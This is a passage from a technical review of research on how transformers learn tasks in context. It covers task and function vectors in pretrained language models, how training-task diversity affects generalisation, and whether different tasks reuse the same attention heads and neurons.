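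### A hidden string of brackets

With dice, regression and simple Markov chains, once the task is known, predicting the next token requires at most the current one. To study a case where earlier tokens also matter, Yan and colleagues hid a string of 20 balanced brackets in each sequence. There are 16,796 such strings, and each one counted as a task. The sequence consisted of random digits from 0 to 5, except that at about a quarter of the positions the next bracket of the string replaced the digit. A string beginning "(())" might appear as "3 ( 5 1 ( 0 ) 2 2 )".

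To predict the next bracket, the network has to know which brackets are still open, and the one to be closed may be far back. At positions where a bracket had to match a distant one, the last three brackets explained almost none of the variation in the network's state. The number of brackets still open explained between 16% and 42%, and the full sequence of brackets so far explained about 97%.

The network had therefore learned the structure, but its state did not settle into a fixed vector for each task plus a contribution from recent tokens. One can still compute the centred average for a given string, but it no longer describes what the network is doing. The earlier results held for Markov chains that depended on up to the last ten symbols, so finite memory alone does not make task vectors fail. They fail when the relevant history has no fixed length and no short summary. Yan and colleagues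 leave open how much natural data has such a summary.

### How far apart the tasks are

The number of tasks is only one measure of variety. A network trained on a thousand nearly identical slopes may not learn to handle different ones. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) drew the training weight vectors only from a cap on the surface of a sphere. They measured the cap's size as the angle between its centre and its edge, so a cap of 180° covers the entire sphere. Then they tested the transformer on tasks from the rest of the sphere, including the opposite side.

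With caps smaller than about 120°, the transformer did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. With larger caps, it did about equally well everywhere. Noise in the outputs raised this threshold to about 135°. The threshold stayed at about 120° in three dimensions, where such a cap leaves out a quarter of the sphere. The result looks more impressive there than in ten dimensions, where a 120° cap covers about 94% of all directions.

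An ideal Bayesian predictor with the cap as its prior could never do this. Its estimate of w always lies within the region that training covered, so its best possible estimate for a task on the far side is the nearest task in the cap. The narrowly trained transformers did beat ordinary least squares, the general method without ridge's pull towards zero, after only a few examples from within their cap, because training had already narrowed the likely values of w.

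Goddard and colleagues then varied the number of tasks, from 4 to 2,048, together with the size of the cap.

| Training tasks | New tasks from the same cap | Tasks from the opposite side |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Fails | Fails |
| Many, from a narrow cap | Succeeds | Fails |
| Many, from a wide cap | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Neither kind of variety could fully replace the other. A network trained on many tasks from a narrow cap learned a method that worked on new tasks, but only within the region its training tasks covered. Testing a model on new tasks that resemble its training tasks could therefore make it seem more general than it is.

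The number of tasks and their spread may also have opposite effects on how quickly a network learns. In Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, the loss could stay almost flat for tens of thousands of steps before the network found a general method, and more tasks made this plateau longer. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) measures diversity by how little the subspaces of different groups of tasks overlap, and finds that more diversity makes the plateau shorter. The two studies also use different architectures and tasks, so their results only hint that spread speeds up learning when a larger number of tasks alone would slow it down.

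What the tasks have in common also matters. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses regression tasks that vary only within a small subspace of a much larger input space. It shows that the main part of the error in inferring the task depends on the size of that subspace, provided the other inputs are nearly uncorrelated with it. A network can thus need few examples even when its inputs have many dimensions, if the tasks differ in only a few ways.

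In all of these experiments, the task changed at random from one sequence to the next, whether there were four tasks or a million. This forced the network to infer the task from the examples, but the kind of solution it learned depended on how many tasks there were, how widely they were spread, how often each one occurred and how long training lasted. Describing pretraining as practice on changing goals leaves out these factors.

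Web text surely contains many tasks, but as Raventós and colleagues point out, it is unclear how to divide a corpus into tasks and measure their diversity. The regression tasks also had an advantage that language may lack, because one short formula solves all of them. No such formula covers translation, arithmetic and dialogue, so a language model could use one general method within each family of tasks but different methods for different families.

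## Task vectors in pretrained language models

Gibson and colleagues made a small transformer switch between stored Markov chains by replacing one average inside it. In October 2023, two groups independently reported that a similar replacement works in language models pretrained on ordinary text, whose tasks nobody has listed. Their largest models had 30 and 70 billion weights and are now several generations old, but researchers in 2026 still build on both methods. The task vectors in these experiments consist of activations, but in older usage the term means the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original ones.

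### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model deals with a prompt of worked examples in two stages. If S stands for the examples, x for the query and T for the whole model, the proposal is

$$T([S,x])\approx f(x;\theta),\qquad \theta=\mathcal{A}(S)$$

Here 𝒜 performs task inference by turning the examples into a single vector θ, and f performs task execution by applying θ to the query. Transformers don't have to work this way, because every layer can read both the examples and the query. A model could keep comparing the query with each example and never form a summary of the rule.

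The test had five steps:

1. Give the model some examples followed by a dummy query, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. Record the activation at the last arrow after layer L. This is θ.
3. Start a new prompt that contains only the real query, "Corn →".
4. When the model reaches layer L, replace the activation at the arrow with θ and let the remaining layers run.
5. Check whether the next token is correct, in this case "Yellow".

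The dummy query keeps information about the real query out of θ. The second prompt contains no examples, so the later layers can get information about the task only from θ. Hendel and colleagues chose the layer L using separate data, and the best choice was a similar intermediate layer in LLaMA models of different sizes.

They used seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights and 18 tasks that involved letters, word translation, grammar or facts, all with answers one token long. With the inserted vector, the models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples. With the query alone, average accuracy was only 10% to 20%. These averages hide large differences between tasks, as some results for the 13-billion-weight LLaMA show:

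| Task | Query alone | Query with inserted vector | Query with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present tense to past tense | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Last item of a list | 7% | 70% | 92% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Previous letter of the alphabet | 5% | 34% | 50% |

In another experiment, the researchers left the examples for one task in the prompt and inserted the vector for a different task. When the examples showed how to pick the last item of a list and the vector came from prompts for picking the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. A vector for forming gerunds overrode past-tense examples 95% of the time. The later layers still had access to the examples, but the model's output mostly matched the inserted vector's task.

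This is good evidence that the two stages are partly separate, though not completely, because most tasks lost some accuracy. Hendel and colleagues note that they did not explain how the model forms the vector or how the later layers use it. Converting the vectors into words gives an occasional hint. In the 13-billion-weight LLaMA, the words closest to the French-to-English vector included "English" and "translate". In the 6-billion-weight GPT-J, the closest words were "other", "name" and "the", yet the vector worked about as well relative to that model's accuracy with examples.

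### A small set of heads for many tasks

The other 2023 paper looked for the attention heads that bring task information to the end of the prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, first averaged each head's output over many correct prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the rule, and replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts. If a is the head, ā_t is its average output for task t, and y is the right answer, the head's effect is

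$$\mathrm{effect}(a)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,\text{prompts}}\Big[P\big(y\mid \text{shuffled},\,a:=\bar a_t\big)-P\big(y\mid\text{shuffled}\big)\Big]$$

They kept the heads with the largest effects, which came to 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in the largest Llama 2. The *function vector* for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task:

$$v_t=\sum_{a\in\text{chosen heads}}\bar a_t$$

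In each model, one set of heads serves every task, and only their outputs change between tasks. This is partly because the method averages each head's effect over tasks, which favours heads that matter for many of them. A head that is vital for a single task could score too low to be included.

The common set still worked well. Todd and colleagues added the function vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, at the end of a prompt with no examples. On six representative tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the largest Llama 2. On 34 further tasks, GPT-J reached 46% with the vector and Llama 2 reached 74%. These figures count only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten genuine examples.

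Todd and colleagues tested whether the vector simply makes a certain type of word more likely, such as the names of capitals. They converted each vector into word probabilities and built a new vector that matched the original on its top 100 words. For capitalising a word, accuracy fell from 71% with the original vector to 6% with the rebuilt one. For naming capitals, it fell from 83% to 58%, so the list of likely words explains much more of the effect on that task.

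These heads also appear to matter for tasks that weren't used to select them. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) selected heads on 26 tasks and ablated them on 19 others, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy with ten examples dropped substantially in every model. Four of the 19 tasks were variants of earlier ones, but the result suggests that the heads carry information about tasks in general.

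The same experiments led to a reassessment of induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier match. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that these heads play a major role in general in-context learning, even in large models. In most of the models Yin and Steinhardt tested, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap. However, heads that ranked high in one role tended to rank fairly high in the other, so ablating induction heads can also remove heads that carry the task.

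To separate the two roles, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, this did about as much damage as removing random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still impaired the models badly. The two kinds of head had similar effects only in the smallest model. Induction heads mattered more for a different ability, measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of ordinary text than the 50th. Part of the earlier disagreement therefore came from using "in-context learning" for both abilities.

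Yin and Steinhardt also tracked attention heads during training. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. They speculate that copying is easier to learn and helps the network develop the more complex function-vector mechanism.

### Other templates, instructions and answer formats

A vector that records the task, and not just the look of the prompt, should still work when the format changes. Hendel and colleagues varied the examples and the dummy query and found that vectors for the same task stayed close together, but all their prompts used the same arrows. Todd and colleagues added their function vectors to prompts in 20 other templates. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-J averaged 40% accuracy with the vectors and 6% without them, although results varied widely between templates.

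The vectors also worked in running text. Given the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J almost never produced the antonym of x within five tokens, but with the antonym vector it did so 68% of the time.

Instructions are a harder case because the model reads a description of the task instead of inferring it from examples. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, cite a 2025 finding by Davidson and others that function vectors from instructions come from a mostly different set of heads than function vectors from examples. To look for something common to both kinds of prompt, they converted each head's output into words. They called a head a *lexical task head* if, in at least a tenth of the prompts, at least one of its top ten words described the task. In one version of Llama 3.1, the same head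 produced "cities" when the task was to name a capital and "companies" when it was to name a product's maker.

On average over 17 tasks, 73% of a task's lexical heads were the same for instructions and examples. Transferring the heads' average outputs to a bare prompt such as "Japan:" restored between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, and outputs from the two kinds of prompt had similar effects. Outputs from the same heads on a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have this effect, so it depended on the content of the outputs as well as on which heads were active.

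These heads also help explain why wording matters. The model's accuracy on the same antonym questions could differ fourfold between prompts. Prompts that led to correct answers activated the lexical heads more strongly, and amplifying the heads' output made some failed prompts work. The evidence suggests that the model has at least two representations of the task, one that depends heavily on prompt style and one that depends on it much less. The second may be incomplete, since the search could find only representations that translate into recognisable words.

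The required form of the answer can also affect how well a task vector works. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested function vectors and Hendel-style task vectors on sentences such as "I do not call customer service often." The vectors restored up to about 90% of performance in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B on finding the negating word. Accuracy on identifying the words that the negation affects ranged from 0% to 50%, depending on the model, the type of vector, and whether the model had to copy out the affected words, put them in brackets or give only the last one. Both models had answered all the test sentences correctly when given ten examples, so the vectors were missing something that the examples provided.

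In small networks, the format used in training can determine whether a task vector forms. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on regression tasks and a simple arithmetic task. They found usable vectors when each training prompt began with a placeholder token and nothing separated an input from its output. When they put a token between the two, like the arrow in Hendel and colleagues' prompts, they found none. They suggest that pretrained models can use the arrow as an anchor because they have already learned its meaning.

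Even with the right format, inserting a vector worked less well in deeper networks, where information about the task was spread over several layers. In a three-layer network, it gave a squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for guessing. In eight-layer networks, it worked hardly better than guessing. These networks still learned well from examples, so a network can infer a task without recording it at any single point.

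Yang, Lin and colleagues produced strong task vectors by adding a second term to the loss, which penalised errors on a new query when the network had only the vector and no examples. Ordinary training on the next output had not been enough to produce them. When placed in a middle or late layer, the vector worked nearly as well as the examples. On the arithmetic task, networks trained this way also performed much better when the rule changed partway through a prompt.

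### How examples and tasks combine

A prompt with ten examples has to yield one vector. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, estimated each example's share by letting the last position read only that example and the query. If v_i is the function vector obtained this way from example i, the vector for the whole prompt is approximately

$$v\approx\sum_i w_i v_i$$

They fitted one weight w_i for each position in the prompt and used the same weights for every prompt in a batch. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the weighted sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the true vector. Inserting the sum into a prompt without examples recovered most of the true vector's effect.

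In ordinary prompts, later examples usually received more weight. This changed when two thirds of the examples were ambiguous, meaning that they fit more than one task. "Paris → Paris", for instance, fits both capitalising and copying words. The function-vector heads then attended more to the unambiguous examples, and this effect grew when information from earlier examples was available to later ones.

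Bayes' rule has a similar structure. If the examples are independent given the task, each one adds a term to the log-odds between two tasks, and an example that fits both equally well adds nothing. The resemblance is loose because a head's attention weights add up to one, so its output is closer to a weighted average of the examples than to a total that grows with each new one. Wang and colleagues used the same separators in all of their prompts, so they did not test whether examples in different formats combine in the same way.

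The examples in a single prompt can also demonstrate different tasks. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 a mix of sums, with equal numbers answered in digits, English, French and Spanish, followed by "91 + 83 →". The model gave the four correct answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11. It thus gave weight to all four tasks but favoured one, which the mixture formula allows if some tasks were more common in pretraining.

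In a smaller Llama 3 model, task vectors from mixed prompts lay between the vectors for the separate tasks, at positions that reflected the proportion of examples from each task. When the researchers inserted weighted averages of two task vectors into prompts without examples, the model again gave probability to both answers. However, it produced more irrelevant answers than it did with real mixed prompts, and its probabilities followed the proportions less closely, so blending vectors explains only part of how the model handles mixed prompts. When the model writes a longer answer, it usually continues with just one task after the first token.

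Task mixtures can arise by accident. Yang, Li and colleagues gave a model examples that paired Siri with Apple and Hwasong-6, a missile, with North Korea, then asked about the Bluesmobile, the car from *The Blues Brothers*. The intended task was to name the maker, Dodge, but North Korea is also a country, and the model answered "America". In prompts like this, the lexical heads for naming the maker were less active and those for naming the country were more active.

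### Rules that a single vector cannot carry

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that an inserted task vector works like a single example made by blending all the examples in the original prompt. They derive this for a simplified transformer with linear attention. If the columns of X and Y are the inputs and outputs of the examples, and β holds the blending weights, the vector contains one blended input Xβ and one blended output Yβ. Leaving out constants, the rule that the model infers from it is the matrix

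$$W=(Y\beta)(X\beta)^{\top}$$

This matrix has rank one, so the prediction for any query is a multiple of Yβ. Suppose the task is to swap two words, so that Wx = y and Wy = x. Both x and y must then be multiples of Yβ, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W to both sides gives x = cy = c²x, so c must be 1 or −1. The only swaps a rank-one rule can perform are therefore copying its input and reversing its sign.

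Dong and colleagues tested this prediction in a Llama model with 7 billion weights by combining familiar tasks with their inverses. In the case-swapping task, for example, the model had to turn "a" into "A" and "B" into "b".

| Pair of tasks | Forward only, vector | Reverse only, vector | Both directions, vector | Both directions, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and upper case | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
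| English and Italian | 78% | 74% | 47% | 70% |
| Present tense and gerund | 95% | 97% | 41% | 80% |

With the case-swapping vector, the model got the letter right but the case wrong about half the time. Copying and antonyms, the two exceptions the theory predicts, still worked with a vector 98% and 73% of the time. When the prompt contains the examples themselves, the model evidently uses more information about the task than this one vector holds.

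Taken literally, though, the theory implies that every prediction is a multiple of the same vector, so a model could not answer "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan. Real models with an inserted vector do give both answers, so their later layers must supply knowledge that the linear model lacks. The conjecture therefore explains what goes into the vector more convincingly than how the rest of the model uses it. It also led to an improved method, which inserts a separate vector at every arrow of a prompt with a few examples. On swapping tasks with one example, this raised accuracy only from 60.4% to 61.8%.

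Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, replaced the fixed vector with an operation that depends on the query. They started from an exact formula for the output u of an attention head in a prompt with examples:

$$u=w\,u'+b$$

Here w is the share of the head's attention that stays outside the examples, u′ is what the head would output if it ignored them, and b is what it brings in from them. A head that puts 70% of its attention on the examples has w = 0.3. A fixed vector can imitate b but not the scaling of u′, which varies with the query. The researchers averaged w and b over a set of prompts, then applied them throughout the model to new queries without examples. They call the result a *task operator*. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy was as follows:

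| Task | Query alone | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a word | 0% | 49% | 37% | 67% | 69% |
| Reverse a sequence | 0% | 9% | 21% | 60% | 67% |
| Remove duplicates | 0% | 9% | 57% | 66% | 77% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 59% | 74% | 64% | 79% | 91% |
| Harder maths problems (MATH500) | 19% | 26% | 22% | 51% | 61% |

Much of the operator's advantage comes from acting in more places. On reversal in the smaller Qwen3-4B, it reached 8% when applied only to the fixed parts of the prompt, and 39% when also applied to the query's content and to the answer as the model generated it. The evidence that scaling is essential is weaker. On the fixed parts of the prompt, removing either w or b reduced translation to zero, but ordinary task vectors, which do no scaling, reached 44% in the same model. The query template was also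 the same each time, so these results do not show that the operator would work with a different format.

A vector can also closely imitate the effect of the examples without isolating the task. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, judge a vector by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with examples and its predictions with the vector. Lower divergence generally went with higher accuracy. They then trained a linear map to take the model's final activation on a query without examples and predict how adding examples would change it. This improved average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier methods on eight classification tests. But the predicted change is applied after the last layer, so it must include the effect of carrying out the task as well as inferring it.

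### An argument or a selector

A task vector changes the task while the query and all the weights stay the same. Two quite different arrangements in the later layers could make this possible:

$$y=g(x,\theta)\qquad\text{or}\qquad y=\sum_k s_k(\theta)\,g_k(x)$$

In the first, the vector is an *argument*, an extra input to the shared function g. In the second, it is a *selector*, where each g_k is a part dedicated to one task, and s_k(θ) is close to one for the part the vector turns on and close to zero for the rest. The cue that switched the neuron from AND to OR by lowering its threshold was an argument. In the recurrent networks trained on 20 tasks, a cue that silenced a group of units acted more like a selector.

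As with the mixture formula, the model's outputs alone cannot distinguish the two possibilities, even with blended vectors. If the vector for copying the first of two numbers is blended with the vector for copying the second, a model with two dedicated parts might run both at half strength. A single copying head that divided its attention between the two numbers would produce the same mixture of answers.

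Combining the ablation and replacement tests described earlier could decide whether a task vector is a selector or an argument. Using the same query, researchers could insert the vectors for tasks A and B in turn and ablate the heads and neurons after the insertion point that matter most for A. The model should still perform B if the vector is a selector. If it is an argument, performance on B should drop too, and the ablated components should perform different computations under the two vectors. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations cannot answer this question because they removed the heads that carry the task vector, which damaged task inference.

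Some evidence from factual questions supports the idea that the task representation steers general lookup heads towards one of many facts. Yang, Li and colleagues also studied retrieval heads, which look up facts about a subject. For Japan, these facts might include "Tokyo", "Japanese" and "kimonos". When the researchers amplified the lexical task heads, more retrieval heads produced the correct answer, and each added more to that answer's score. The same result could occur if each type of fact had its own retrieval heads, so distinguishing the two explanations would require following the same heads from one task to another. Unrelated tasks often used different lexical heads, which suggests that any sharing is greatest among similar tasks.

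Function vectors can sometimes be combined by arithmetic. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item of a list, added the one for naming the capital of the first item, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country in a list 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it was given ten examples instead. The same method produced the antonym of the last word only 7% of the time, compared with 25% with examples. The model probably has no part dedicated to naming the capital of the last country in a list, so the success suggests that it can set which word to use separately from what to do with it. Each setting could still work by turning on a part of the model for one sub-problem.

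## Whether different tasks use the same parts of a language model

Swapping task vectors can change which task a model performs on a query, but it doesn't show which attention heads and neurons the model uses to perform that task. To find out, researchers identify the parts of a network that matter for each task, then compare those parts across tasks.

### Masks over frozen weights

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) froze the weights of a trained network and learned a *mask* for each task. A mask is a list of ones and zeros that keeps some weights and removes the rest. They trained each mask on examples of its task, with a penalty that removed every weight the task did not need. The remaining weights were the network's part for that task. The mask could not rescale weights, since rescaling might have produced a function that the original network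 never computed.

They used the masks to test two properties. A network *specialises* if it uses different weights for different functions, and it *reuses* weights if it performs a given function with the same weights wherever that function is needed.

One test of specialisation used networks trained to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. An extra input, the cue, named the operation. The masks for the two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers but fewer in between. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which explains part of the low overlap. With the mask for one operation, a feedforward network tended to perform that operation even when the cue named the other. This is weaker evidence for separate parts than it seems, because training a mask only on addition does nothing to preserve the weights that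 carry the cue.

To test reuse, they gave networks four numbers, a, b, c and d, and trained them to output both a + b and c + d. Each sum had its own inputs and outputs. These are the results for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network:

| Weights kept | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those in the mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those in the mask for a + b | 2% | 100% |

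A network that had to add two separate pairs of numbers learned addition twice, once for each pair. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this happens because sharing one adder would require the network to bring both pairs to the same place in the same form and then send the answers to different outputs. Such routing is hard to learn because ordinary weights transform information as they move it. In another experiment, a network learned a series of image tasks that differed only in the order of the pixels. The tasks shared few weights until the network had no free weights left.

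The evidence in 2020 was that ordinary networks develop specialised parts for different functions but do not reuse them when the same function is needed elsewhere. The double-addition result doesn't carry over directly to language models, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text. Two sums in different parts of a prompt therefore pass through the same neurons, and attention can help route information between positions. But a transformer can still learn the same function separately in two layers, or for two forms of input.

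Csordás and colleagues tested a small transformer on translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. After training it on all the commands, they learned a mask over its weights using only some of the commands. The masked network did much worse on the combinations they had left out, even though the remaining commands illustrated all the rules. Some weights therefore served particular combinations rather than the general rules.

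### Two puzzles with mostly the same heads

Evidence from a language model was more favourable to reuse. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the first, the prompt described Matthew and Robert having fun at school, and the model had to continue "Robert gave a ring to" with "Matthew". In the second, Colored Objects, the prompt described three objects of different colours and asked for the colour of one.

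The circuits were traced with *path patching*. This method replaces one attention head's output with its output from a run on a different prompt, lets the change reach only a chosen later component, and measures how much the answer shifts. Repeating this backwards from the answer identifies a chain of heads.

In the names task, early heads detected that "Robert" occurred twice. *Inhibition heads* steered later *mover heads* away from Robert, and the mover heads copied the remaining name. In the colours task, early heads matched the object in the question to its earlier mention, and a different set of heads steered the mover heads towards its colour. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 (78%) were the same in both tasks.

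GPT-2 Medium answered 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. The inhibition heads were active on these questions but spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads to attend only to the two wrong colours. They did the same with a fourth head, which lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new errors. When they changed only the inhibition heads, accuracy was 81.5%, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names.

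The same heads can therefore do the same job on quite different content. But the researchers had to supply the information about which colours were wrong, so the experiment shows only that the later heads can use this information, and leaves open whether the model can produce it.

The 78% is probably not typical either, because the researchers chose the colour task after noticing that its solution resembled the one for names. In another task they examined, the model had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Of the 18 components in that circuit, three also belonged to the circuit for names and four to the one for colours. Four of the 16 components in the circuit for naming capital cities were shared with both.

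Overlap also fell in larger models. The ten most important heads for the name task and the ten for the colour task shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But at least four of the top ten name-task heads in GPT-2 XL also acted as mover heads on the colour task, where they mattered less. A larger model has more heads that can do a given job, so two tasks may use the same method without relying on the same heads.

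### What an overlap score measures

The usual measure of overlap between the parts used for tasks A and B is the number of parts in both sets, divided by the number in at least one of them:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The *Jaccard index*, also called intersection over union, is the number of parts two sets share divided by the number of parts in their union. It is lower than the share of each set's parts that the other set also contains. For example, if two sets of equal size have half their parts in common, the index is one third.

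Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) show in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* how much the answer can depend on the choice of measure. They compared five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with five functional ones, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which box holds an apple. In each of five models with 2 to 8 billion weights, they looked for the smallest set of connections between attention heads and blocks of neurons that preserved at least 85% of performance on each task. They replaced the activity on all other connections with activity from a corrupted prompt that had a different answer.

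The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, and 0.11 both between two functional tasks and between a formal and a functional task. By this measure, the models had no common region for language. The most similar pair of tasks, with an overlap of 0.43, was naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to.

Differences in circuit size limit these scores. The circuit for verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's connections on average, and the one for coloured objects contained 3.00%. Even if the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger one, their overlap would be only 0.24.

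The measured overlap also depends on the unit counted. Every block of neurons belonged to every circuit, so the overlap is complete when whole blocks are counted, but it is much lower with finer units. Nearly all the connections common to all the circuits ran from one block of neurons to another. Hanna and colleagues call these shared blocks and connections an "MLP backbone", after the technical name for the blocks. Removing the backbone at least halved the size of the circuits, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

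The Jaccard index also gives a vital connection the same weight as a marginal one. As an alternative, Hanna and colleagues kept only the circuit for task B intact and measured how well the model performed task A:

$$F=\frac{m_B-m_0}{m-m_0}$$

Here m is the whole model's performance on A, m₀ is its performance when all of its parts carry corrupted activity, and m_B is its performance with only B's circuit intact. This *cross-task faithfulness* had a median of 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 across the two groups, depending on which group the circuit came from. When the researchers clustered the tasks by these scores, the formal tasks formed a separate group.

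Formal tasks depend on more similar mechanisms than the overlap between their circuits suggests, but one formal task's circuit typically recovered only about a tenth of the model's performance on another. Large circuits can also score well simply because they include more of the model, and a circuit can score higher by leaving out parts that work against the task.

### Forty-six tasks in six large models

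Han and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using eight tasks on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine on the physical world, and nine on people's feelings, beliefs and relationships. These four domains correspond to networks that neuroscientists have identified in the human brain. They tested six models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 24 to 123 billion weights.

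To find the neurons that matter for a task, they used *attribution patching*:

1. Write two versions of a problem that differ slightly but have different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is".
2. Run the model on both versions and record the activity of every neuron at the last token of the prompt.
3. Calculate how much a small change in each neuron's activity would alter the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative.
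4. Multiply this sensitivity by the difference in the neuron's activity between the two versions.
5. Add up the results over all the problems in the task and keep the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores.

In symbols, the score of neuron i on one problem is

$$a_i=\left(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

where z is the neuron's activity and m is the preference for the original answer. Suppose a neuron's activity is 2.0 after "keys" and 0.5 after "key", and each extra unit of activity raises m by 0.1. Its score is 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. A neuron that responds strongly to "table" in both versions scores zero.

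Each task's set contained between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Since all the sets within a model are the same size, this means that two tasks shared about 23% of their neurons on average if they were in the same domain and about 6% if they were not. An algorithm that sorted the tasks into four groups using only their overlaps came close to recovering the four domains.

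The scores only estimate what a neuron does, so Han and colleagues also changed the neurons' activity directly. While the model worked on one task, they set the activity of another task's top neurons to what it would have been on the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

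| Domain of the ablated neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. Formal reasoning also dominates the average of 25.9, because its 20 tasks account for about two thirds of the same-domain pairs. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the average to 19.1. Many of the formal tasks are very similar, such as adding two numbers written as digits and adding two written as words.

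The size of these effects also depends partly on the type of ablation, because activity from the alternative problem pushes the model towards a specific wrong answer. In one model, Han and colleagues also tried replacing each neuron's activity with its average. Performance then fell by 8.0 points within formal reasoning, instead of 32.9, and by 0.6 points in other domains, so the damage was much smaller but still selective.

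These modules match broad domains, not individual prompts. When the researchers ablated the neurons for one arithmetic task, the model lost more accuracy on another than it would have if each task used a separate part. But tasks in the same domain shared fewer than a quarter of their top neurons, so a domain is not a single uniform module.

### Shared subject matter or shared computation

Tasks in the same domain tend to share subject matter, such as objects and materials in physical problems or people and feelings in social ones. Neurons that respond to this subject matter could produce the four groups even if they play no part in the reasoning.

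To check this, Han and colleagues tried to recover the domains from the prompts alone. They scored each grouping on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

| Basis for grouping the tasks | Agreement with the four domains |
|---|---|
| Overlap of important neurons | 0.78 |
| Sentence embeddings, which represent a prompt's meaning as a vector | 0.39 |
| Average of standard word vectors | 0.36 |
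| Shared vocabulary | 0.12 |
| One language model's own input vectors | 0.04 |

Neuron overlap reflects more than similar wording. In a regression, two tasks from the same domain still had higher overlap after controlling for each measure of similarity. But the coefficient for sharing a domain was 0.14 when controlling for sentence-embedding similarity, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the simpler measures. Controlling for embeddings may over-correct, since an embedding that captures what a physics question is about also captures its domain.

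GPT-2 Small, another control, got both versions of a problem right 77% of the time on the language tasks but at most 9% of the time in any reasoning domain, where guessing would give 25%. In this model, the same analysis separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. The dataset alone therefore does not produce the separation among reasoning domains.

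However, GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem. Attribution patching relies on the model responding differently to the two versions, so there was little for it to measure. The control cannot show what the method would find in a model that distinguished the two versions but reasoned badly about them.

Format is another possible explanation, because seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template, with two worked examples and a one-word answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in comparing two tasks that both end in "yes" or "no". Any components the tasks have in common might combine the evidence, or they might only produce the answer.

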